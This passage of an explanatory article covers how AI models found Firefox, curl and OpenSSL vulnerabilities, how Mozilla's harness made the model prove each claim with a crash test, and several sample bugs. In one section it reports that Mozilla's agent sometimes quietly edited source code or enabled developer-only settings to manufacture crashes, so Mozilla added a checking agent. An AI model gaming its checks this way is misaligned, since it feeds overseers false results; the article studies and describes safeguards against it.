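But Rogers checked only a small part of what he eventually sent. According to ZeroPath, he opened 20 pull requests himself, and curl's maintainers made about 130 more patches from the raw output. Most of the useful findings reached curl unreviewed, as slop normally does. But Stenberg, who knew the code far better than Rogers did, had asked for them after seeing enough of Rogers's work to expect the rest to be worth his time.

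AISLE and OpenAI automated more of the checking. In *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works*, Fort describes AISLE's system, which finds flaws, validates them and writes patches. OpenAI's Codex Security first describes what a program does and whom it trusts, then, where possible, tries to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated test environment. OpenAI says false positives fell by more than half during the trial period but gives no starting rate.

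Some of these reporters had financial incentives, as the senders of slop did. Rogers was evaluating scanners for his employer and wanted to give something back to open source. But AISLE first reported to curl through HackerOne, under the name Giant Anteater, while the bounty was still running. AISLE counts 29 valid findings before curl stopped paying, 24 of them credited in code changes and five published as CVEs. AISLE and ZeroPath also had products to sell, and both have used curl's praise in their marketing. A company in that position loses far more from a false report than an anonymous bounty hunter does.

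AISLE's best results were in OpenSSL, the encryption library that much of the internet uses. On 27 January 2026, the day after curl gave notice that its bounty was ending, OpenSSL published 12 vulnerabilities, and AISLE had reported all of them. One was rated high severity, and three had been in the code since 1998–2000. Fort runs AISLE, but OpenSSL's chief technology officer confirmed that the company had reported the vulnerabilities and praised the quality of its reports.

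### Claude Opus 4.6 and Firefox 148

The work on Firefox began as a test of a model. In late 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to reproduce known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's researchers wanted a harder test, so they collected past Firefox vulnerabilities and checked whether the model could find them again in old versions of the browser. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, report that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reproduced a high percentage. Because it might have seen some of them in its training data, the researchers then told it to look for new vulnerabilities in the current version.

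They began with Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages. It can be studied separately from the rest of the browser, and it regularly runs untrusted code. After 20 minutes, Claude reported a use-after-free bug. One researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox, and then two colleagues did the same. They filed it in Mozilla's bug tracker with a description and a patch that Claude had written and they had checked.

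By the time they had done all this for one bug, Claude had produced 50 more distinct inputs that crashed the program. A Mozilla researcher got in touch while they were sorting through them. After a technical discussion and a few more hand-checked vulnerabilities, Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each finding, even if it wasn't sure a crash mattered for security. Stenberg had done much the same with Rogers about five months earlier.

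Over about two weeks, Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. The Hacker News (2026) dates the scan to January, but Anthropic dates the discoveries to February in a chart, and Mozilla says it received them that month.

Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* says that "skepticism is earned" for AI-assisted reports because so many have been false. Anthropic's test cases persuaded Mozilla's engineers, who began landing fixes within hours. Each test case had been cut down to the minimum needed to trigger the bug. The engineers told Anthropic that suggested patches and detailed demonstrations of the flaws had also helped them trust the reports. Mozilla wrote its own fixes for the vulnerabilities, so the suggested patches were probably most useful as explanations of what was wrong.

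Of the 112 reports, 22 described vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high, 7 moderate and 1 low, gave each its own CVE, and fixed them all in Firefox 148, released in late February. The other 90 were ordinary bugs. Many of the less serious findings were assertion failures, in which a program's built-in check detects a situation that should never arise. Fuzzers find many of these, but the model also found kinds of logic error that Mozilla's years of fuzzing had missed. By 6 March, Mozilla had fixed more than 100 of the bugs, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

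Mozilla confirmed 22 of Anthropic's 112 reports as vulnerabilities. That is about 20%, not far above the 15% confirmed rate of curl's bug bounty before the AI slop. But most of the reports curl rejected in 2025 described nothing worth fixing, while Mozilla seems to have counted every report from Anthropic as a real bug of some kind, since the 22 vulnerabilities and 90 other bugs add up to exactly 112.

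Anthropic had already announced in February that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software. Fort complained that Anthropic had shared little about how severe they were or how maintainers had responded. The Firefox results are better evidence because Mozilla rated the flaws and published its own account. Anthropic also says the 14 high-rated flaws are equal to almost a fifth of the high-rated flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025, which would put the 2025 total a little above 70.

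A vulnerability can be rated high even if nobody can use it to take over a computer. To test whether the vulnerabilities could be exploited, Anthropic gave them to Claude and asked it to write attacks that could read and change a file on the target machine. Claude succeeded with two of them in several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both attacks worked only in a test environment without Firefox's sandbox and some of its other defences. At that point the model was much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, but Ben Asher and colleagues doubted that the gap would last.

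### Before Mythos Preview

Open-source projects were already getting useful AI findings before Claude Mythos Preview came along in April 2026. By the end of February, curl, OpenSSL and Firefox had all fixed vulnerabilities that people found with earlier AI systems, from at least four organisations. Mozilla had also started using Opus 4.6 itself, and Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) mentions dozens of further vulnerabilities found after Anthropic's reports. Firefox's security fixes rose to between 60 and 70 a month in February and March, about double the busiest month of 2025. Mythos Preview contributed a great deal to the much bigger jump in April, but Mozilla already knew how to use such a model by then.

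Bad reports kept arriving after the good ones appeared. While Anthropic was sending Mozilla its 112 reports, Log4j was still receiving a flood of mostly false ones. The people sending them could have bought a scanner for the price of a restaurant lunch, or used a free trial as Rogers did.

Mythos Preview is an especially poor explanation for the end of the slop at curl. The slop was over by late April, when few outsiders had access to the model, and curl did not receive its own Mythos scan until 6 May. Stenberg's explanation is that security researchers had learned to use AI well, and that by then all the modern models were good at finding flaws.

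## February to April 2026: how Mozilla made the model test its own claims

After fixing the first bugs that Anthropic sent in February 2026, Mozilla's engineers built their own harness, the software that lets a model read code, run programs and see the results. Mozilla's earlier audits had produced too many false claims for engineers to check. With the harness, the model first had to back up each claim by writing a test case that made Firefox fail.

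Mozilla built the harness on top of its fuzzing system, which already had most of the necessary parts. To fuzz a browser, engineers need builds with AddressSanitizer switched on, a program that loads test pages in them and records crashes, and a list of crashes to ignore. All of this works just as well when a model writes the test pages.

### One file at a time

Firefox has tens of thousands of source files, far too many for an agent to search closely, so a model ranks them first. In *How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos* (Vo, 2026), Mozilla's Brian Grinstead explains that the model gives each file two scores, one for how likely it is to contain a memory error and one for how easily a web page can reach its code. Large files that handle web pages directly rank near the top. Mozilla then considers how thoroughly earlier runs have searched a file and whether they mostly found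 duplicates.

The harness gives the model one file, tells it that the code contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and demonstrate it with a test case. Mozilla doesn't know whether the file contains a bug. This would be a bad instruction if a person had to read the answers, because it encourages the model to invent bugs. In the harness, an invented bug wastes only computing time, and the instruction presumably keeps the model from checking the file superficially and reporting no bugs.

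The model reads the file, identifies a possible bug, and works out how a web page could trigger it. It then writes that page and opens it in a build of Firefox with AddressSanitizer. Mozilla has published some of the tools for this step as *Firefox security audit MCP tools*. One loads the page, reports whether the browser crashed, and returns the log. It leaves out crashes Mozilla knows to be harmless, such as common hangs when the browser shuts down. Another tests the JavaScript engine separately and doesn't count ordinary JavaScript errors as crashes.

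If a test doesn't trigger AddressSanitizer, the model gets that result and tries again. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* quotes Grinstead as saying that a test either triggers AddressSanitizer or it doesn't, and that you tell the agent to keep working until it does. One bug took the model fourteen attempts. Anthropic calls a tool like this a "task verifier", meaning a trusted way of checking whether an agent has done what it was asked to do. Anthropic had used such tools in its own search for Firefox bugs.

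### A false claim and a true one

Suppose the model is working on a file that handles button labels. It notices a function that copies a label into a 64-byte block of memory without checking the label's length, and predicts that a long label will overflow the block. To test this, it writes a page containing a button with a 10,000-character label. If the prediction is right, AddressSanitizer will stop the browser and identify the copying function.

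The page loads normally because all the code that calls the function cuts the label down to 60 bytes first. The model hadn't looked at that code. It tries setting the label from a script, then changing it after the page has loaded, but neither causes a crash. The run ends, and the harness drops the claim without sending it to an engineer.

A maintainer who received the same claim as a written report would have a harder time rejecting it, because the function exists and does lack the check. The maintainer would have to find every place that calls the function and confirm that each one shortens the label, the kind of work that could take curl's team hours.

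Now suppose that the model finds other code in the same file that saves the address of a menu item, runs one of the page's scripts, and then goes back to the item. If the script has removed the item, Firefox may have freed its memory, and the code will be reading memory that no longer belongs to the item. The model writes a page with a script that removes the item. Firefox doesn't crash, because the page still refers to the item elsewhere, which keeps it in memory. The model removes that reference and tries again.

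This time AddressSanitizer stops the browser. Its output shows that the memory was reserved, freed and then wrongly read at the places in the code the model predicted. The match matters because a strange page can crash a browser for reasons unrelated to the claim. An engineer can open the same page in the same build and see the same crash within minutes, before reading the model's explanation.

### Crashes that prove nothing

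The model could also have produced a crash that seemed to support the false claim. It could have called the copying function directly with a long label, which skips the code that shortens it, or deleted that code and rebuilt Firefox. Either way, AddressSanitizer would have reported a real overflow, but one that no web page could trigger. The report in defnull's example has the same flaw, because the reporter made an internal function fail by calling it directly.

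Grinstead told Vo that Mozilla's agent sometimes quietly changed the source code to create a vulnerability, or switched on settings that only developers use. This isn't surprising, since the agent's task was to cause a crash and both methods could do that. Mozilla therefore added a second agent, which checks each successful test for altered code, unrealistic settings and other invalid assumptions before an engineer sees it.

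The verifier has to distinguish realistic settings from unrealistic ones. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program FAQ* makes a similar distinction for outside researchers. Settings that users can change on the normal preferences page are supported configurations, but those available only on the hidden about:config page typically aren't. A bug that depends on a hidden setting usually earns a small bounty or none, although Mozilla may still rate it as serious for its own purposes.

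By May 2026, according to Grinstead, fewer than 15 false positives had reached Mozilla's engineers. Most depended on a changed precondition, such as a testing preference or a private programming interface, and Mozilla updated the harness after each one to prevent similar ones. Mozilla credited Claude Mythos Preview with 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150 alone, so false positives made up at most about 5% of what the engineers received. At curl in early 2025, about 95% of reports were not vulnerabilities. That figure includes reports of ordinary bugs, so the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but this explains only part of the gap.

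### Testing sandbox escapes

Mozilla allows the model to change Firefox's source code only when it is looking for sandbox escapes, which lead from a content process into the parent process. Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for these in its first experiments with the harness. An attacker attempting a sandbox escape has normally already taken over the content process with another bug and can run any code there. If the model had to find that other bug first, it could hardly test the parent process at all.

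The model may assume that an attacker already controls the sandboxed content process. It simulates the takeover by editing Firefox's code, but Mozilla requires that the edited code run only in that process. The parent process must run the same code that users have.

For example, a content process might ask the parent for one of ten stored items by sending a number from 0 to 9. Ordinary Firefox code never sends anything else, but an attacker who controls the content process could send 5,000, so the model is allowed to change the content process to do the same. If the parent doesn't check the number and reads past the end of the list, the model has found a real flaw. If the parent does check the number and the model deletes that check, the resulting crash only shows that the check was necessary.

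The rule gives the model only the powers a real attacker would have at that point. Mozilla did not invent it for AI. Its *Client Bug Bounty Program*, which pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for a sandbox escape, also lets them assume that the attacker controls the content process. The programme applies the same reasoning to certain software libraries that Firefox isolates in a sandbox of their own. A researcher may plant a memory flaw in such a library, but must then show that an attacker could use it to escape the sandbox.

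The model edits a local copy of the code inside an isolated virtual machine that cannot publish the changes, so they never become part of Firefox. When the analysis ends, the harness saves the findings to an internal database and destroys the machine.

### Why finding bugs was not enough

At first, Mozilla's engineers watched the agent work in a terminal window and adjusted its instructions as it went. Once the results were good, they ran many copies in parallel, each on a temporary virtual machine with its own target file. By then, finding bugs was no longer the slowest part of the work. Mozilla calls a system for finding bugs "necessary but not sufficient", because somebody has to deal with everything it finds.

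The first job is to remove duplicates. Agents working on separate files can find the same flaw, and fuzzers or outside researchers may already have reported it. Mozilla's published tools include several that let an agent search its bug tracker and read old reports for earlier versions of a finding. Each remaining bug then needs a severity rating, an engineer who knows that part of the browser, a patch, a review and a place in a release.

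After a finding passes verification, another agent proposes a fix. The harness then rebuilds Firefox with the fix and opens the test page again. If the browser no longer crashes, the patch has probably fixed that particular failure. Anthropic also recommends running the project's normal tests to make sure the patch hasn't broken anything else.

Patches that pass these checks can still be too narrow. Grinstead told Vo about one case where the agent's fix was correct, but an experienced engineer saw that the same check was missing in several related places and broadened the patch. The test page couldn't have revealed this because it tested only one of those places. Every AI-written patch therefore goes through Mozilla's ordinary review.

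Mozilla thinks other projects can reuse a harness but will have to build the rest of the pipeline themselves, because it depends on their code, tools and habits. Mozilla adjusted its own pipeline many times, and the people running it stayed in close contact with the engineers who received the bugs. Changing the model is easier, and when Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it put the model into the pipeline it was already running. It reports that better models find more potential bugs, write better test cases and explain the bugs more clearly.

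Fixing the bugs takes far more people than finding them. Mozilla's 423 security fixes in April 2026 come to about 14 a day. 何 (2026) reports in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that by November, security fixes were taking up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier. A project that copied the harness but lacked the engineers would end up with a long list of proven, unfixed vulnerabilities in software that people are using.

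A fix doesn't protect users until they install it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that a freely available model could work out attacks on Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September 2026 (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*).

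### How much does the proof add?

Mozilla changed its model, instructions and software within a few months, so its results can't show how much of the improvement came from requiring test cases. Grinstead splits the credit roughly 50–50 between the model and the harness, according to *How Claude Mythos found a 15-year-old bug in Mozilla Firefox* (Lenny's Newsletter). *REVELIO* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a controlled comparison.

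REVELIO is a system for finding memory errors in C and C++ programs. A cheap model reads each file and lists anything suspicious. Many of these suspicions can be wrong, because a stronger model then tries to write an input that triggers each suspected error. When the stronger model reports success, REVELIO runs the input again in a fresh process and checks for a sanitizer report, so that an old crash or a misread log doesn't count as a success.

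The researchers tested REVELIO and three general coding agents on 100 programs, each with one known vulnerability, and told every system which file to look in. They instructed the coding agents to follow the same method of first suspecting a vulnerability and then confirming it, but no software enforced this.

| System | Vulnerabilities claimed | Confirmed | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorcar with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 31 | 28% |
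| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 97 | 39 | 60% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 107 | 55 | 49% |
| REVELIO with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 175 | 175 | 0% |

REVELIO's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers counted a claim as false if rerunning its test didn't confirm it, and REVELIO makes a claim only after doing the same check itself. The number of vulnerabilities it found is better evidence. REVELIO found 69 of the 100 known vulnerabilities, while Claude Code, the best of the others, found 53 with a more powerful model.

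In a smaller test, Hou and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 throughout and changed only how they directed it. With a bare request, the model found 6 real vulnerabilities, and a third of its claims were false. With the most detailed instructions, it found 11, but 31% of its claims were still false. With the full harness, it found 14 and made no false claims. The numbers are small, but the results suggest that telling a model to confirm its findings works much less well than having software confirm them. If the people who sent slop to curl had added "make sure this is real" to their prompts, it might not have helped much.

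In March 2026 Mozilla began requiring similar evidence from outsiders. Under *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), a report qualifies for a reward only if it includes a simple test case that reproduces the problem and either a crash log or an analysis of the cause. The reporter doesn't have to develop a full attack. Reports with no credible evidence get a much lower priority. Outsiders had also been competing with Mozilla's own tools to find the same bugs, so Mozilla now gives its automated systems seven days to find a problem first.

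These rules require the person making a claim to do much of the work of checking it. They wouldn't have kept the fake HTTP/3 report from reaching curl, since it included what looked like a test. But they would have given the maintainers a reason to run that test before reading the rest of the report, and the test could not have worked.

### Real flaws that fail the test

The harness drops a claim when the model can't demonstrate it, but that doesn't show the code is safe. One bug took fourteen attempts, so Mozilla would have missed it if it had limited the model to ten. REVELIO missed 31 of the 100 known vulnerabilities even though it had the right file.

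Dropping unproved reports can discard a much larger share of real vulnerabilities in web applications. *ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to prove published vulnerabilities in such applications. Because an agent can't reliably judge its own success, a separate program on another machine decides whether each attempt had the expected effect. The system proved 10 of 25 vulnerabilities. All 25 were known to be real, so a project that dropped everything unproved would have thrown away the other 15. People also leave out proofs. Oke and colleagues estimate from a sample that about half of the security advisories GitHub published in May 2026 came without a proof.

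Mozilla can tolerate missing some real bugs this way because it chose to search its own code, can search the same file again with a better model, and has more bugs to fix than it can easily handle. But a maintainer who rejects a single report from a stranger may never hear about that flaw again. Giving unproved reports a low priority, as Mozilla does, is safer than rejecting them, though a low-priority report can wait a very long time.

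AddressSanitizer also can't detect logic or trust flaws, because they involve no memory error. One Firefox bug from this period let a compromised content process send any image to the parent process as a wallpaper, which the parent would then decode. This doesn't cause a crash, but image decoders sometimes have flaws, and an attacker could have exploited one in the parent process, which runs with full privileges. To find the bug, the model had to reason about how far the parent should trust what it receives, which Mozilla describes as difficult to automate.

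One remedy is to turn other kinds of failure into crashes. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds assertions to the program under test, such as one that stops it if somebody reaches the administrator's page without logging in. The system can also test for the harm directly. To check whether an attacker could read private files, it hides a random secret in a file and accepts the proof only if it returns the secret. The model can't guess the secret, so a confident explanation isn't enough to pass. The researchers also reviewed every test environment by hand to make sure the model couldn't get a proof accepted without carrying out the attack.

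Someone still has to decide what the program should forbid, and that depends on the project. The projects in the study had not defined this precisely, so Shakevsky and colleagues had language models infer from the official documentation where each program should stop trusting its input. They acknowledge that their system may still prove an attack that the maintainers consider out of scope.

### Severity after the crash

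A reproduced crash also doesn't show how much the bug matters. Antiproof requires two proofs, one that the flaw exists and one that an attacker could gain something from it on a realistic system. When the researchers scanned 50 widely used projects, simple pattern-matching flagged 17,574 suspicious places. The system proved a flaw in 1,212 of them, about 7%, and a usable attack in 510. For the operating system FreeBSD, it proved 180 flaws but only 3 attacks. Some of the other 177 flaws may also be exploitable, since failing to find an attack doesn't rule one out.

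Hou and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for new vulnerabilities in seven mature programs. They set aside 16 crashes of a common type that rarely has serious security consequences and reported them as ordinary bugs. That left 19 vulnerabilities, all with working tests. All 19 scored moderate or worse on CVSS, the standard scoring system for vulnerabilities, but the researchers judged about half to be low severity.

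Mozilla avoids much of this argument by rating a bug "sec-high" if normal browsing can trigger a use-after-free or an out-of-bounds access. It doesn't try to build an attack first, because it assumes that someone could exploit the bug with enough effort. This sometimes overstates the danger, but wrongly deciding that a bug is harmless could leave users exposed, and Mozilla would rather spend the time fixing the next bug.

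Even this shortcut requires more than the crash log. Someone has to judge whether the victim would need to do anything unusual, which lowers the rating to moderate, and determine which process the error occurred in. For example, reading the wrong memory in the parent process doesn't count as a sandbox escape for the bounty unless the researcher shows how it lets an attacker run code there. Mozilla generally leaves the ratings to people experienced in evaluating vulnerabilities, who meet weekly to review unrated bugs.

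## April and May 2026: what the Mythos Preview reports contained

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept it from the public because of concerns about its cybersecurity capabilities. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that only a handful of organisations could use the model, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had confirmed it could carry out multi-stage attacks on networks by itself. Mozilla had an early version before the announcement. Because the model was still secret, Mozilla's developers hid some bug reports that they would normally have made public.

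On 21 April, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, announced the first results in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026). (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know about before the software's maker has a fix.) Firefox 150, released that week, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found with Claude Mythos Preview. In 2025, Mozilla typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month. At that pace, fixing 271 would have taken about nine to fourteen months.

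Holley wrote that in 2025 one such bug would have been "red-alert" for well-defended software. That is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's record, since it fixed a little over 70 high-rated vulnerabilities that year, more than one a week. Receiving hundreds at once was new, though, and Holley described the "vertigo" his team felt when the findings came in. He gave no examples, so outsiders had to rely on Mozilla's account of how good the findings were.

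Grinstead, Holler and Braun published the examples on 7 May, in the engineering post that also described Mozilla's pipeline. Most readers still couldn't try the model on their own code. The first publicly available Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, came out in June (Space Daily, *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public*, 2026).

### "Suddenly, the bugs are very good"

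Mozilla contrasted its new findings with the AI-written slop it had received a few months before and wrote that it was "difficult to overstate" how much had changed. But outsiders had sent the slop, while the new findings came mostly from Mozilla's own searches, after the harness had discarded any bugs the model couldn't demonstrate. Mozilla also mentioned a significant rise in reports from outsiders but didn't rate their quality.

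Mozilla said that finding bugs, building test cases, and explaining cause and impact all improve together with a better model. Gains in the first two multiply. If part of the browser contains 100 bugs, a model that finds 30 of them and can write a working test for a third of those gives the engineers 10 bugs to fix. A better model that finds 50 and can write a working test for 60% of those gives them 30, three times as many, although neither ability has doubled.

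Iain Ireland, who works on Firefox's JavaScript engine, gave much the same explanation in May. He had never used Mythos Preview and was judging from the reports he received. His best guess was that the model was slightly better than its predecessors in enough ways to matter, and he compared it to a lump of uranium just big enough to start a chain reaction.

Better explanations can save time after a bug is found, but the developers were less impressed with the AI's explanations than the post suggests. Another developer on the JavaScript engine, who goes by sfink online, found that the AI's analysis of a problem was usually wrong in some subtle but important way. The patches included with the reports sometimes helped clarify the problem, but sfink still had to work out the right fix. Grinstead told TechCrunch, in an article that MEXC republished, that for every bug in the May post, one engineer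 had written the patch and another had reviewed it. "We have not found it to be automatable," he said.

### Twelve reports, opened early

Mozilla normally keeps detailed security reports private for several months after it ships a fix. This protects people who are slow to update, since a report contains nearly everything an attacker needs to start building an exploit. In May, Mozilla made 12 reports public early because so many people were interested and it wanted other software makers to start searching their own code urgently. Mozilla tried to draw the 12 from different parts of the browser but called the selection "somewhat arbitrary".

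The 12 are therefore good evidence of what the model could do at its best, but not of what a typical finding looked like. One reader in an online discussion of Mozilla's post suspected that a bug in XSLT, an old browser feature, was included because of an argument over removing XSLT from browsers. Four of the 12 concern sandbox escapes, and a fifth concerns an escape from the separate sandbox around some software libraries.

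An earlier entry in Mozilla's bug tracker, for CVE-2025-1009, shows what a good report contains. An outside researcher submitted it, and Mythos Preview was not involved. It lists the steps that lead to the flaw. At the seventh step, Firefox resets its XSLT component, which still has the address of a document whose memory is being freed. The report also includes a file that triggers the error and the AddressSanitizer log.

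The log's first line identifies a use-after-free. The next line shows that Firefox tried to read eight bytes in a content process, so an engineer can tell that the sandbox still separated the attacker from the rest of the computer. The log then lists the functions that were running, each with its file and line number.

The Mythos Preview reports nearly always came with a test case, which even human researchers don't always provide. In *Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a discussion that HieronymusBosch started, a developer who writes as mccr8 explained that an engineer fixing a security bug sometimes has only a list of functions from a crash or a vague warning from a tool that analyzes code.

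### A table with too many rows

One of the 12 bugs was in how Firefox lays out tables. A web page can make a table cell cover several rows by giving it a "rowspan". A rowspan of 0 makes the cell continue to the end of its section of the table, however long that is. Firefox stores the number of rows in a 16-bit field, which can't hold a number above 65,535, and it reduces any larger number a page requests.

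A rowspan of 0 gets past that limit because 0 is a small number. Firefox then has to work out how many rows the cell covers. If a script has added more than 65,535 rows, the count doesn't fit in the field and starts again from zero. A cell that covers 65,540 rows can be recorded as covering 4, and any code that relies on that number then handles the table incorrectly.

Mozilla described the test case as extremely small and said that fuzzers had missed the bug for years. A few lines of script can add the rows in a loop. To trigger the bug, a fuzzer would have to put a rowspan of 0 and an enormous table on the same page, since either one alone is harmless. Fuzzers also tend to favour small pages because they can test far more of them in the same time.

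About 14 years ago, when this field had only 13 bits, an entry in Mozilla's bug tracker described tables that came out wrong after 8,190 rows. A developer suggested taking three bits from the neighbouring field for columns, which would raise the limit to about 65,535. Firefox's field now has 16 bits, so somebody evidently enlarged it. A later reviewer would have seen a large field and a check on the numbers going into it, and might reasonably have thought the problem was solved.

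### A lookup inside a lookup

The XSLT bug was 20 years old. XSLT is a language for turning data files into web pages, and its key() function finds items by their labels. Firefox keeps an index of these labels in a hash table, which it can search quickly. When the table fills up, Firefox copies it into a larger block of memory and frees the old one.

Suppose a page calls key(), and Firefox notes the address of an entry in the table. Before Firefox has finished with that entry, the page's instructions cause a second call to key(). The second call adds entries, the table runs out of room, and Firefox moves the table. When the first call resumes, it uses the old address, which is now in freed memory.

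The code works correctly unless one lookup starts inside another and the inner one makes the table move. Random testing would rarely produce both conditions. Testing may also have skipped key() for a time. In an old entry in Mozilla's tracker, a tester complained of having to turn it off in the fuzzer because of a different bug, in which calls to key() kept repeating until the browser ran out of memory. A developer wrote a patch for that bug, so this can explain only part of the 20 years. Someone also found CVE-2025-1009 in the same component, but either didn't notice the older bug or didn't report it.

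### Distant parts of the browser

Another bug, 15 years old, involved the `<legend>` element, which captions a group of form fields. The test case had to combine unusual conditions in parts of the browser that have little to do with captions. Mozilla named three of them: the limit on how deeply functions can call one another, extra properties that a script adds to an object on the page, and the cleanup of groups of objects that refer only to each other.

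Someone reviewing the caption code would have had little reason to think about any of these conditions. A fuzzer might produce each one separately, but it would need all three together and in the right order. If the browser doesn't crash, getting two right looks the same as getting none right, so the fuzzer gets little feedback that it is close. Mozilla called the model's test case a "meticulous orchestration" of the conditions.

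### A wallpaper in the wrong process

The wallpaper bug was simpler. The parent process would decode any image that a compromised content process sent it. To exploit this, an attacker would also have needed a flaw in the image decoder, and Mozilla called that flaw hypothetical.

Fuzzers had little chance of finding this because nothing goes wrong when the parent receives a normal image. A reviewer could also read the code and see that it worked as intended. To see the danger, the reviewer would have to ask who could have sent the image and whether a process with full access to the computer should be decoding it.

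### What the model could do that fuzzers couldn't

Mozilla's April post said that fuzzing covers Firefox unevenly because some parts of the code are harder to fuzz than others. Until recently, only people could find many of the remaining bugs, by reasoning about the source code. The developer mccr8 gave the example of file formats that contain a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the file so that a program can detect damage. If a fuzzer changes the file at random, the checksum no longer matches, and the program rejects the file before reaching the faulty code. A model can read the faulty code, decide what the file should contain and calculate the right checksum. A programmer can write a fuzzer that calculates the checksum too, but has to know that it's needed.

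Ireland was most impressed by bugs in which Firefox checks something and acts on the result later. For example, Firefox might check that a list has ten items, run a piece of the page's own code, and then read the tenth item. If the page's code has shortened the list, the check no longer holds. Ireland thought AI had an advantage here because it starts from the code and can look for ways to make one of the code's assumptions false. A fuzzer can try far more situations, but it chooses them less well.

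Some of the tests were elaborate. To reach one bug in the code that looks up internet addresses, the model had to imitate a malicious DNS server by intercepting calls to the operating system and supplying its own answers. For another bug, it sent Firefox thousands of certificate fingerprints at once to slow down a copying operation long enough for something else to interfere with it. A third test edited the source code of Firefox's colour picker to imitate a person choosing a colour. Mozilla normally allows source code edits only in tests of sandbox escapes, but this edit only replaced a click that an automated test couldn't make.

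The findings lean towards memory errors, partly because AddressSanitizer makes them the easiest kind to confirm. To widen the search, mccr8 suggested that Mozilla add a function that crashes the browser only when run in the parent process. A model could then prove a sandbox escape by triggering that crash, even without corrupting memory.

### Escape attempts that failed

Mozilla's engineers also read the logs of searches that found nothing. They saw many attempts to escape the sandbox through prototype pollution, a method that outside researchers had used successfully in earlier years. In JavaScript, many objects can take their default properties from one shared object, their prototype. If the parent process checks whether a page has permission to open a file and finds no value recorded for that page, it may use the prototype's value instead. An attacker who can change the prototype could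 then give every page that permission at once.

After several such reports from researchers, Mozilla stopped fixing the bugs one by one and changed Firefox so that the parent process freezes these prototypes by default. Mythos Preview repeatedly tried this route and failed. Mozilla said seeing this was more rewarding than finding and fixing more bugs.

The failed attacks are useful evidence that the defence works, because they were serious attempts by a model that could construct the tests described above. Human researchers rarely report failed attacks to a software maker, whereas the harness logs all of the model's. But Mozilla didn't say how many attempts the model made, and a failed attack shows only that this model didn't find a way around the defence.

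### Could a person have found them?

Holley wrote that Mozilla had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find but the model can't. He also wrote that Mozilla hadn't seen any bugs "that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher".

The first of these claims is harder to support because it is about what the model misses. Mozilla could test it by giving the model old versions of Firefox containing flaws that people had found, and counting how many it missed. Anthropic had tried something similar with Claude Opus 4.6, but Mozilla published no such test of Mythos Preview.

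The second claim is more believable, since Mozilla's engineers could study each bug and had years of experience with the work of top researchers. Still, a bug looks easier once somebody has shown how to trigger it. Nobody had reported the bug in `<legend>` for 15 years, even though Mozilla pays outsiders for such reports. A person could presumably have found it with enough time, but few people have the necessary skill, and each can study only a small part of the browser.

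Holley's argument for optimism depends on that shortage. An attacker needs only one bug and can spend months of an expert's time finding it, while Mozilla has to protect all of its code. If a machine can cheaply find everything an expert can, the attacker loses much of this advantage. Holley concluded that the flaws in Firefox are finite and that "we can finally find them all".

His colleagues were more careful in May. They wrote that they had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. sfink thought it was still unclear whether AI would find nearly all the bugs of certain kinds, or whether its findings would slow to very few while many other bugs remained in the code. Models have also kept improving. In November, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). A file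 in which Mythos Preview found nothing may still have bugs that a later model can find.

Developers also add new code every day, which can introduce new bugs. Holley acknowledged in a footnote that AI-written code might make programs too complicated for people to understand, and that bugs could then grow more complex faster than the tools for finding them improve. In May, Mozilla planned to have its system examine new patches as developers added them to Firefox, to catch some bugs before they reached users.

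### How many claims were false?

Mozilla's May post contains no false positive rate, and several readers asked for one. Mozilla's developers have since given figures for different stages of the process, and these figures are easy to confuse.

The first stage consists of every bug the models suspected. In the discussion that HieronymusBosch started, sfink vaguely remembered an early total in the mid-thousands for Opus and Mythos Preview together, and said most of these suspicions were false. If the total was 5,000, the 271 bugs in Firefox 150 would be about 5% of it. Counting the bugs AI found for other releases that spring might bring the share closer to 10%. This is a very rough estimate based on one person's memory, but not far from the 5% of reports curl was confirming in early 2025.

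The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the harness encourages them to guess and then test their guesses, while people are supposed to finish checking before they send a report to curl. But it shows how much work the software saved. The curl team spent at least an hour and a half on each report, and at that rate one person would have needed about 7,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, to reject 4,700 false claims.

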